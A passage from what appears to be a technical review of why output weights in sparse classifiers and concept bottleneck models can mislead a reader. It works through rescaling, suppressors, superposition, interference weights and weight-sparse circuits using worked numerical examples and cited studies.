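An ordinary output layer fitted directly to $z$ gives the score $w^\top z$. The random concepts can reproduce this score exactly if some $\tilde{w}$ satisfies $W_c^\top \tilde{w} = w$. Such a $\tilde{w}$ almost always exists when $k$ is at least $d$. With fewer concepts, the average squared error falls linearly as $k$ rises. If $d$ is 1,000, 250 random concepts remove a quarter of the error and 1,000 remove all of it.

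This trick works only with many output weights per class. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the direction a class needs. If the data vary equally in all directions, that one concept explains about 1% of the variation in the class's score, and the best five explain only a few per cent. The concepts must therefore carry relevant information if a class has five output weights, but not if it has 1,000.

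For this reason, VLG-CBM compares models by accuracy at the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero output weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[w_{kj} \neq 0]$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and the term in the sum is 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. Without this control, a bottleneck with a dense output layer could look better than a sparse one only because it had more weights to recover information from the original network.

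Equal sparsity doesn't guarantee that the concept names are right, as a later test of VLG-CBM showed. VLG-CBM trains its concept units with help from an object detector, which looks for each concept only in training photographs of the classes for which the language model suggested it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name with random text and kept the rest of this procedure. In the examples it shows, the model still classified images correctly using just one or two concepts.

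The random names worked because the procedure had already revealed the class. If the detector looks for a nonsense phrase only in photographs of goldfinches, all its matches will be in those photographs, so the unit can learn to detect goldfinches. The output layer will then have a short list of named units for "goldfinch", but the names will be meaningless. The 2026 paper also tests a version of VLG-CBM that looks for every concept in every photograph, which removes this information about the class.

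## When does a large weight fail to mean a large influence?

Even if every hidden unit in a classifier has a clear and correct name, the size and sign of a unit's output weights can mislead a reader. This is because many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same classifier, and the best weight for one unit depends on what the other units supply.

### Rescaling a unit

A rectified linear unit computes $\max(0, a)$, where $a$ is its bias plus the weighted sum of its inputs. Multiplying its input weights and bias by a positive number $c$ multiplies its activation by $c$ too, and dividing its output weights by $c$ cancels the change:

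$$\frac{w}{c}\,\max(0,\ c\,a) = w\,\max(0,\ a)$$

If the activation $a$ is 0.3 and the output weight is 2, the contribution is 0.6. Rescaling with $c = 10$ makes the activation 3 and the output weight 0.2, so the contribution is still 0.6. The classifier gives the same answers on every input, but one of its output weights is now a tenth of its original size.

This freedom can make a sparsity penalty ineffective. If training adjusts all the layers together but penalises only the output weights, it can shrink those weights and enlarge the input weights until the penalty is almost zero, without setting any output weight to zero. Wong and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the hidden units fixed and standardising their activations before fitting the output layer.

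A squared penalty on every layer fixes the scale but doesn't make units comparable. For example, a unit might feed one class with a weight of 2. If its input weights have a combined size of 8 (the square root of the sum of their squares), the equivalent version with the smallest penalty, ignoring the bias, has input weights with a combined size of 4 and an output weight of 4. If the combined size is 0.5 instead, both become 1. The output weight therefore depends partly on how large the unit's input weights have to be.

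The simplest remedy is to multiply each output weight by the standard deviation of the unit's activation, which gives the weight that the unit would have after standardising:

| Unit | Output weight | Standard deviation | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Same unit, rescaled by 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Almost constant unit | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Unit active on 1 image in 1,000 | 6 | 0.032 | 0.19 |

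The third unit has a large weight, but its activation hardly varies. If the activation is always close to 3, the unit adds about 15 to the logit of every image, as a bias would. Standardising moves this constant part into the bias and leaves a weight of 0.05, which is a better measure of how much the unit distinguishes one image from another.

The fourth unit shows a drawback of standardising. Its activation is 1 on one image in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, so it has little effect on average and its standardised weight is small. But on the images that activate it, it adds 6 to the class's logit, which multiplies the odds of that class against any class the unit isn't connected to by about 400. A unit that detected a single ImageNet class would behave like this, since each class makes up about a thousandth of the images. Readers should therefore check how often a unit is active before ignoring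 its small standardised weight.

Sigmoid units can't be rescaled exactly, because their activations must lie between 0 and 1, but at low activations they nearly can be. Raising a unit's bias by 0.69 changes an activation of 0.05 to about 0.095, so about half the output weight would give nearly the same contribution. Ayinde and Zurada's digit classifier had activations in this range. Their training target of 0.05 for each unit's average activation limits such rescaling, at least until fine-tuning.

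### Reversing a unit

Sigmoid units have another kind of freedom, which affects the sign of the weight. If $s(a)$ is the sigmoid function, then $s(a) = 1 - s(-a)$, and so

$$w\,s(a) = w - w\,s(-a)$$

Reversing the sign of a unit's input weights and bias replaces $s(a)$ with $s(-a)$. To keep the classifier the same, one then reverses the sign of each output weight and adds the old weight to the bias of the corresponding class.

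Suppose a unit detects the loop in a 6. Its activation is 0.9 when there is a loop and 0.1 when there isn't, and its weight to "6" is 4:

| Image | Original unit | Contribution | Reversed unit | Contribution plus 4 from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 + 4 = 3.6 |
| No loop | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −3.6 + 4 = 0.4 |

A loop counts for "6" in the original version, and the absence of a loop counts against "6" in the reversed version. Both descriptions are correct, and a reader who works out what the unit responds to will reach the same conclusion from either. Readers make a mistake when they interpret the sign alone, for example by counting the black squares in a weight diagram to see how much of the evidence is negative.

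Nonnegative output weights don't solve this on their own. A unit with negative weights from the pixels in the loop and a positive weight to "1" satisfies the constraint, but missing ink in the loop then counts as evidence for a 1. Requiring nonnegative weights in every layer prevents this reversal, because reversing a unit would make its input weights negative. More ink in a pixel with a positive path to a class then always raises that class's logit. The penalty that Ayinde and Zurada use makes most weights nonnegative but not all, so a reader still has to check for negative weights along the path.

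Rectified linear units can't be reversed in this way. Since $\max(0, a)$ equals $a + \max(0, -a)$, the reversed network would need another unit to supply $a$, and adjusting a bias can't do that. When Wong and colleagues refit an output layer to existing units, what each unit responds to is already fixed, so no reversal can occur.

### Adding a constant to a column

With softmax, adding the same number to all of a unit's output weights changes no probability. Friedman and colleagues point out that the data alone therefore cannot determine the weights. The penalty resolves this ambiguity, because columns of weights that give the same probabilities can have different penalties.

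Take a unit whose weights to three classes are (3, 3, 0). Subtracting 3 from each gives (0, 0, −3), and subtracting 2 gives (1, 1, −2). All three columns produce the same classifier:

| Column | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squares | Natural description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 18 | Counts for classes 1 and 2 |
| 0, 0, −3 | 3 | 9 | Counts against class 3 |
| 1, 1, −2 | 4 | 6 | Some of each |

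Friedman and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty subtracts the median of the column and a squared penalty subtracts the mean. An elastic net subtracts a number between the two. For the column (3, 3, 0), L1 therefore gives (0, 0, −3) and the squared penalty gives (1, 1, −2), while a nonnegativity constraint rules out both. So two research groups with identical classifiers could report different findings, one that a unit supports two classes and the other that it opposes the third.

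A nonnegativity penalty is zero for the columns (3, 3, 0), (4, 4, 1) and (103, 103, 100), so it doesn't determine a single column. In the last one, every class seems to depend heavily on the unit. This is one way the digit classifier could have reached logits above 50 for all three digits.

Because L1 subtracts the median, a zero weight means that the unit treats that class like a typical class. The unit can still change that class's probability. Suppose three classes each have probability 1/3, and the activation of a unit with weights (0, 0, −3) rises by 1. The probability of class 3 falls to 0.02, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.49, even though their weights are zero.

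A positive weight can even lower the probability of its class. For a small change in the activation of unit $j$, the probability of class $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial h_j} = p_k\left(w_{kj} - \sum_l p_l\, w_{lj}\right)$$

More activation in a unit raises the probability of a class only if the unit's weight to that class is above the unit's average weight. This average counts each class in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 to "cat", 5 to "dog" and −1 to "bird", on an image where their probabilities are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The average is 4.55, which is above the weight to "cat", so raising the activation by 1 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.05 to about 0.003.

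With an even number of classes, an L1 penalty may not determine a unique column of weights. Consider a news classifier with four topics and a unit that separates two of them from the other two, with weights (2, 2, 0, 0). Any number from 0 to 2 is a median of this column, and subtracting any of them from all four weights leaves the L1 penalty at 4. If the penalty is an elastic net, its squared term, however small, makes the result (1, 1, −1, −1), which has four nonzero weights even though two would give the same classifier. A count of nonzero weights can therefore overstate how complicated a small output layer is.

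The constant that the penalty subtracts from a unit's weights matters less for ImageNet. A sparse layer with 20 to 30 weights per class connects a typical unit to only about 1% of the classes, so the unit's median weight is zero and a nonzero weight is an exception. With only a few classes, it is safer to compare two rows, because the difference $w_{kj} - w_{lj}$ does not depend on that constant. To compare whole columns from two networks trained with different penalties, one can first subtract each column's median.

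### Units that carry the same information

A weight also depends on what other units do. Suppose one unit detects a cat's ears and another its whiskers, and every training photograph that shows one shows the other equally clearly. The two activations are always equal, so only the sum of the two weights affects the classifier's answers. If the best sum is 2, training could find any of these pairs:

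| Weight on ears | Weight on whiskers | L1 cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | −10 | 22 | 244 |

Without a penalty, training might produce the third pair, whose two enormous weights have the same small combined effect as the other pairs. Both penalties discourage this pair, and a nonnegativity constraint rules it out, so sparse and nonnegative layers are easier to read in this respect than ordinary ones.

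The L1 penalty is the same for the first two pairs, and for any other nonnegative split of the weight, while the elastic net always gives the second pair. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for least-squares fitting. The same argument works with softmax, because the data still determine only the sum of the two weights, and the squared part of the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal.

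The choice of pair may matter on new photographs. If a photograph shows a cat's ears but not its whiskers, the first pair contributes twice as much to the logit of "cat" as the second. The training data contained no such photograph, so we can't tell from the data which pair would work better.

Two units don't have to be identical for this to happen. Suppose we fit a linear score to two standardised units, A and B, by least squares. Their correlations with the target are 0.81 and 0.80, and their correlation with each other is 0.99. With a penalty strength of 0.3, the weights are:

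| Penalty | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, 99% L1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Elastic net, 50% L1 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

With the first penalty, unit B gets a weight of exactly zero although it predicts the target almost as well as unit A. Zou and Hastie give an upper bound on the difference between the weights of two correlated inputs, but the bound loosens as the squared part of the penalty weakens. An elastic net that is 99% L1, like the one Wong and colleagues used to time their solver, always gives exact duplicates equal weights but can give near-duplicates very different ones.

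One can test whether a unit with zero weight is informative, as unit B is here, by deleting the unit that has the weight and refitting the layer. Without unit A, unit B gets a weight of 0.50, nearly the same as A had.

Biologists face this problem when they look for genes related to a disease. Zou and Hastie note that genes in the same biological pathway can be highly correlated, and that an ideal method would select the whole group. Friedman and colleagues compare penalties on measurements of 3,571 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia. L1 can give nonzero weights to at most 72 genes, the number of samples. A squared penalty gives all 3,571 genes nonzero weights, but much smaller ones. The elastic net tends to average highly correlated genes and add them to the model together.

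Sharing the weight among correlated units makes the list more complete but can make an important feature look unimportant. If ten identical units share a weight of 2, each has a weight of 0.2, and all ten rank below a lone unit with a weight of 0.5, even though together they have four times its weight. It makes sense to group highly correlated units and add up their weights before ranking.

### Units that cancel noise

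A unit can also have a large weight when its activation, taken alone, is no guide to the class. Suppose unit 1 responds to cats but also to bright light, and unit 2 responds only to bright light. Bright photographs contain cats as often as dim ones do:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dim light | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cat, bright light | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
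| No cat, dim light | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| No cat, bright light | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Unit 1 can't classify all four photographs by itself, since its activation is higher for the bright photograph without a cat than for the dim one with a cat. Unit 2 is useless by itself. Subtracting unit 2's activation from unit 1's classifies all four correctly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who read only these weights might wrongly conclude that bright light is evidence against a cat.

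Statisticians call an input like unit 2 a suppressor. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem suppressors cause in brain research. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from many sensor readings, then assume that the brain activity occurs at the sensors with the largest weights. But a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat can have a large weight if it helps to remove the heartbeat from another sensor's reading, so a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place.

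A suppressor's weight can be positive and larger than the informative input's weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative sensor, and both weights are positive because the noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the informative sensor, 0.04 for the suppressor, and 0.92 for their combination.

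Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for a general version of the problem. The first input is a signal $z$, equal to 1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. The second is only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$, and the correlation between the two noises is $c$. The best weights are in the proportion

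$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the informative input's weight to the suppressor's is 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Standardising helps only a little here, since the suppressor's weight is still more than half the size of the informative input's.

### What a nonnegativity constraint loses

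With these numbers, the best classifier is right 96.9% of the time. A classifier that computes a single score and can't use negative weights does best by ignoring the suppressor, and is right 86.8% of the time. Here the constraint makes the weights easier to interpret, since the only nonzero weight belongs to the informative input, but it lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points.

A softmax layer can keep a suppressor even when its weights must be nonnegative. In the cat example, unit 2 could have weights of −1 to "cat" and 0 to "no cat". Adding 1 to both gives 0 and 1, which satisfies the constraint and leaves every probability unchanged. The suppressor then appears as positive evidence for "no cat", which would mislead a reader who trusted the constraint to remove suppressors. The constraint also can't exclude a suppressor whose weight is already positive, like the one in Haufe and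 colleagues' example.

Requiring nonnegative weights is more restrictive in earlier layers. A hidden unit with nonnegative input weights can't subtract brightness from its input, so the network may have to carry the brightness signal separately to the output layer, where softmax would compare the two signals. A network that allows negative weights could subtract brightness earlier, and its last hidden units might not need a suppressor. Nonnegative weights in every layer could therefore make suppressors more common in the output layer, though this would need testing.

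### Why sparsity doesn't remove suppressors

An L1 penalty sets a suppressor's weight to zero only if the gain in accuracy isn't worth the cost. Haufe and colleagues tested this by simulating 64 sensors on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal was present in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger source of interference was present in the upper left and upper right. They created 100 datasets and fitted classifiers with different penalties, then measured how closely the weights matched the true location of the signal:

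| What they compared with the true signal | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with a squared penalty | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The L1 weights were sparse, but they matched the signal less well than the weights with a squared penalty. All the classifiers had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights appeared consistently across datasets, so they would have passed a test of statistical significance. Refitting the layer on new data can therefore reveal an arbitrary choice between duplicate units, but not a suppressor.

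The activation patterns in the last row are the remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose. Instead of reading the weight of an input, one calculates the covariance between that input and the classifier's score:

$$a_j = \text{Cov}(h_j,\ z)$$

In the four photographs, the score is unit 1 minus unit 2. Its covariance with unit 1 is 0.25 and its covariance with unit 2 is 0, so the pattern correctly shows that only unit 1 differs between photographs with and without a cat. In a softmax layer, $z$ should be the difference between the logits of two classes, because adding a constant to a column of weights would change the covariance with a single logit without changing the classifier.

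A simpler check is the covariance between each sensor and the true class label, which recovered the signal in the simulation about as well as the patterns did. For a hidden unit, this means comparing its average activation on images of the class with its average on other images. Unit 2 averages 0.85 whether or not the image contains a cat.

If a classifier hasn't separated the signal from the noise, inputs that contain only noise will appear in its pattern too. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

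### What the classifier uses and what the data contain

Replacing weights with patterns would be a mistake for someone who wants to know how a classifier works. In the cat example, the classifier does subtract unit 2, as the weight of −1 indicates. Unit 2 drives the class because, if a fault set it to zero, the score of the bright photograph without a cat would rise from 0 to 1.5, higher than the score of a real cat.

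The weight and the pattern can disagree in both directions:

| | Average activation differs between classes | Average activation is the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonzero weight** | Ordinary evidence | Suppressor |
| **Zero weight** | Duplicate of another unit | Unused and uninformative |

If a third unit always had the same activation as unit 1 but a weight of zero, its pattern would also be 0.25, even though the classifier would not use it. Patterns show which units carry information about the class in the data, so the weights are still needed to see which units the classifier combines to reach its answer.

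Much of the disagreement about suppressors comes from this difference. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that definition, many popular explanation methods wrongly mark suppressors as important, including those that set an input's weight to zero, or shuffle its values, and measure how much the error grows. Someone debugging a classifier would still count a suppressor as important, because the classifier performs worse without it.

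A suppressor is uninformative about the class only when considered alone. If unit 1 has an activation of 1.5, the photograph could show a cat in moderate light or no cat in bright light. An activation of 0.5 in unit 2 points to a cat, and 1.5 points to no cat. The classifier uses unit 2 because it carries information about the class once unit 1 is known.

This distinction matters when people act on an explanation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the real outcome the model is meant to predict. It also notes that a model may use an attribute only to remove that attribute's influence from other inputs, so a nonzero weight on a sensitive attribute doesn't by itself show that the model discriminates by it.

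*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that it is difficult to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice, and that the rate may vary considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data in which the informative inputs are known. For hidden units, changing the input can also help. For example, brightening a photograph raises units 1 and 2 by the same amount, so the score stays the same, which shows that the negative weight on brightness is harmless.

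The same reading can apply to the test in which Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to toxic comments. The negative weights in Debiased-BERT's sparse layer may have been there to cancel other units that wrongly raised the toxicity score for identity words. If they had cancelled exactly, adding the word would have left the scores unchanged. But most of the labels flipped, so for that word the negative weights more than offset those units.

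## What if a hidden unit does not stand for one thing?

A list of five hidden units explains a class only if a reader can say what each one responds to. Rescaled units and suppressors make a weight harder to interpret, but each still has a short description. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, so it has no short description. If a unit that responds to both fur and open water has a large weight for "cat", the weight diagram can't show which of the two counts as evidence for "cat".

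### Three features in two units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition: a network stores more features than it has units, so the features have to share. Suppose a classifier for cats, buses and ships needs to detect fur, wheels and water but has only two units in its last hidden layer. It can store each feature as a pattern of activations across both:

| Feature in the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
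|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the output weights are (2, −2) for "cat", (−2, 2) for "bus" and (1, 1) for "ship", any photograph with just one of the features is classified correctly. Water alone, for example, gives logits of 0, 0 and 1.4.

The photographs that activate unit 1 most strongly show fur, and those that activate unit 2 most strongly show wheels. A reader who named the units "fur" and "wheels" would see that both have equal positive weights to "ship" and would conclude that fur and wheels are evidence for a ship.

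To avoid this mistake, the reader has to work out the weights of the features. If feature $f$ adds $d_{jf}$ to the activation of unit $j$, its weight to class $k$ is

$$v_{kf} = \sum_j w_{kj}\, d_{jf}$$

Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the network doesn't store it as a separate number. The example has nine:

| Class | Fur | Wheels | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bus | −2 | 2 | 0 |
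| Ship | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The weight of 1 from unit 1 to "ship" supplies half of the evidence from water, but it also lets fur count as evidence for "ship". This can cause errors when features occur together. A photograph of a cat on a bus gives both units an activation of 1, so the logits are 0, 0 and 2 and the classifier predicts "ship" with a probability of 0.79. If such photographs are rare, the network gains more from storing a third feature than it loses through these errors.

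Sparse output weights don't undo the sharing, and they can make it worse. The weight of −2 from unit 2 to "cat" stops water from counting as evidence for a cat. If a penalty set that weight to zero, the row for "cat" would have one fewer nonzero weight, but water would add 1.4 to the logit of "cat", as much as it adds to "ship".

### Output weights chosen before training

Training usually adjusts the units and the output weights together, so either can adapt to the other. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, tested whether the output weights need to adapt at all. They chose a random output matrix before training, with a row $q_k$ of length 1 for each class and every row perpendicular to the others, and never changed it. The logits were

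$$z_k = \alpha\, \frac{q_k \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert} + b_k$$

where $h$ is the list of last-layer activations and $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length. Without the scale $\alpha$, the product would always lie between −1 and 1, too narrow a range for softmax to give confident answers. Training adjusts $\alpha$, the biases and all the earlier layers. The researchers also proposed using a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are again perpendicular.

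The fixed weights cost almost nothing in accuracy on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

| Network | Images | Learned output weights | Fixed output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
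| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

Qian, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?*, found a larger loss of accuracy. Their DenseNet reached 75.84% on CIFAR-100 with a Hadamard matrix and 77.61% with learned weights. Hoffer and colleagues had reported no loss even when classes outnumbered units, but in Qian and Hayes's tests, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with 512 units for the 1,000 ImageNet classes fell from 69.76% to 66.48% with a fixed random matrix.

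Qian and colleagues also tried the sparsest possible matrix, in which each class has a weight of 1 on its own unit and 0 on all the others. It scored 76.90% on CIFAR-100, better than the Hadamard matrix. A reader learns nothing from these weights, because each unit's activation is the logit of its class.

A diagram of a Hadamard layer would have a white or black square of the same size in every cell, in a pattern fixed before training. The rows for two breeds of dog would differ as much as the rows for a dog and a teapot. The classifier works because the earlier layers learn units that suit this pattern. Most units have a weight of +1 for about half of the classes and −1 for the rest, so training pushes each of these units to be more active for one arbitrary half of the classes. The output weights can therefore encourage polysemantic units even when there are enough units for each feature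 to have its own.

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the pattern of output weights reflects anything about the classes. Long training can also make the weights uninformative. If training continues long after the network fits all its training images, and the classes are equally common, the rows of output weights tend towards an arrangement in which every pair of classes is equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse.

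The pattern isn't always arbitrary. When Wong and colleagues refit an output layer, the units can no longer change, so the weights have to reflect how the units' activations relate to the classes in the data. Arbitrary patterns can also work poorly for language. A fixed random matrix did poorly when Hoffer and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word from a vocabulary of about 33,000. A fixed matrix of word vectors from another method did better, but its perplexity (a measure of error) was 81.2, compared with 74.1 for learned weights. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that words are too closely related, and too unequal in frequency, for an arbitrary pattern to work.

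### Interference weights

The virtual weight of 1 from fur to "ship" is an interference weight: it exists only because fur and water share a unit, and it doesn't help the classifier. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show how such weights arise in a network that has to copy 100 features through 20 units:

$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \max(0,\ W^\top W x + b)$$

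The virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so only 100 of the 10,000 entries, the real weights, would be nonzero. But 20 dimensions have room for only 20 perpendicular directions, so many of the other 9,900 entries, the interference weights, can't be zero. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

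They discuss two definitions of interference. Under the first, it is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the training loss or leaves it unchanged.

Ignoring small weights may not solve the problem, because real weights and interference weights can overlap in size, as they did in a more complicated toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues present all these results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

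*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the 2026 follow-up, looks for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers obtained 4,096 features using a transcoder, a network that imitates part of the model with units that are each active on few inputs. They then calculated all of the about 331 million virtual weights between words, positions, features and outputs, and studied them with two measures.

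A weight's effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without it. For a weight $v$ from a feature with activation $s$ to the logit of class $k$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v^2 \times \text{average of } s^2\, p_k (1 - p_k)$$

A large weight is therefore ineffective if its class is never plausible when its feature is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. In the example, a photograph with fur alone gets a probability of 0.72 for "cat" and 0.27 for "ship". On that photograph, the two measures are:

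| Virtual weight | Size | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur to "cat" | 2 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| Fur to "ship" | 1 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

Deleting the weight from fur to "ship" would raise the probability of "cat" to 0.87. But we can't delete it from the network on its own, because the output weight that carries evidence from fur also carries evidence from water.

A similar mistake occurs in the language model. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output makes "utions" more likely, and "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only do harm, but it does little because other parts of the model outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

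*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports helpful and harmful weights of every size across the whole model, so a reader can't separate them by looking for the largest. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text favour pieces of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. But for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights favour Arabic script.

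In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect at all. About 40% had a negative average, although many averages were too close to zero to distinguish from noise. The positive values added up to about 13 times the negative ones, so the total harm was also small. Effectiveness is a better guide than size because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38.

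The model was still hard to read. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the virtual weights. That is about 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters. They suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description.

These findings about weights between features apply only partly to an image classifier's output layer. The language model maps 256 dimensions to 4,096 possible outputs, so the weight rows for different outputs can't all be perpendicular. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, which is enough for every class to have a row perpendicular to the others. Training also adjusts each output weight directly, and an L1 penalty removes those that don't reduce the loss enough. A weight from a unit to a class is therefore less likely to be useless than a virtual weight is. But if the 2,048 units store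 more than 2,048 features, interference can still obscure how one of those features affects a class.

### Making every weight sparse

If the problem is that features share units, one response is to train a network in which they can hardly do so. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, lowering the fraction they kept over the first half of training. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which discourages the model from spreading a feature across many units. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this is a straightforward way to ensure there are no interference weights, but comes "at a terrible cost".

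The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could do the task with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

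The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units and similar components) and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

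In a circuit for nested lists, the model measures depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and the full model did make this mistake. Correctly predicting an error nobody had yet seen is stronger evidence for the circuit than a plausible description of it.

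The researchers also tested the circuits by ablation. The circuits could do their tasks when every other unit was fixed at its average value, and the full model did much worse without them. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contained polysemantic units.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with a learned translation between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark unit and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's choice of mark changed too, but they consider these results preliminary.

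### Readable circuits that may be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons, and the circuits looked interpretable. But some of them didn't describe what the full model was doing:

- The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.
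- In the full model, one component looked back mainly at the person's name. In the circuit it gave equal weight to every word, and still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names.
- One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.
- Some circuits used a different rule from the model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, and 77 runs succeeded. Many of those circuits had simply learned to choose the opposite gender to the second name. They gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

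Drori blames the search for these results and says they don't count against training with sparse weights. Holding thousands of nodes at fixed values changes the model a lot, and a search for the lowest loss can find circuits that do well by exploiting those changes. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have had around 100 nodes.

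In the comments on the post, one researcher praised the demonstration that nodes change their roles, but had generally found that setting nodes to their averages gave smaller circuits than setting them to zero. Another had seen similar problems in related work and suggested a harder test in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch off. A circuit that works only because the removed nodes happen to cancel would fail this test. Gao and colleagues had already written that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so the two sides disagree less about the method than about how far to trust the circuits it has produced.

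Reading a sparse output layer doesn't require such a search, because a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing on any input. But the same problem can arise when someone looks for the smallest set of units that keeps a classifier accurate and presents that set as the explanation.

Deleting weights after training doesn't seem to give the same benefit as training with sparse weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits in an image transformer had more nodes on average after pruning, although two of the four comparisons were too uncertain to rule out no change. The circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights, but pruning 70% or 90% of a network's weights already leaves 3.3 or 10 times fewer. The circuits therefore had fewer connections because weights had been deleted, and the computation was no simpler.

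### Replacing units with learned features

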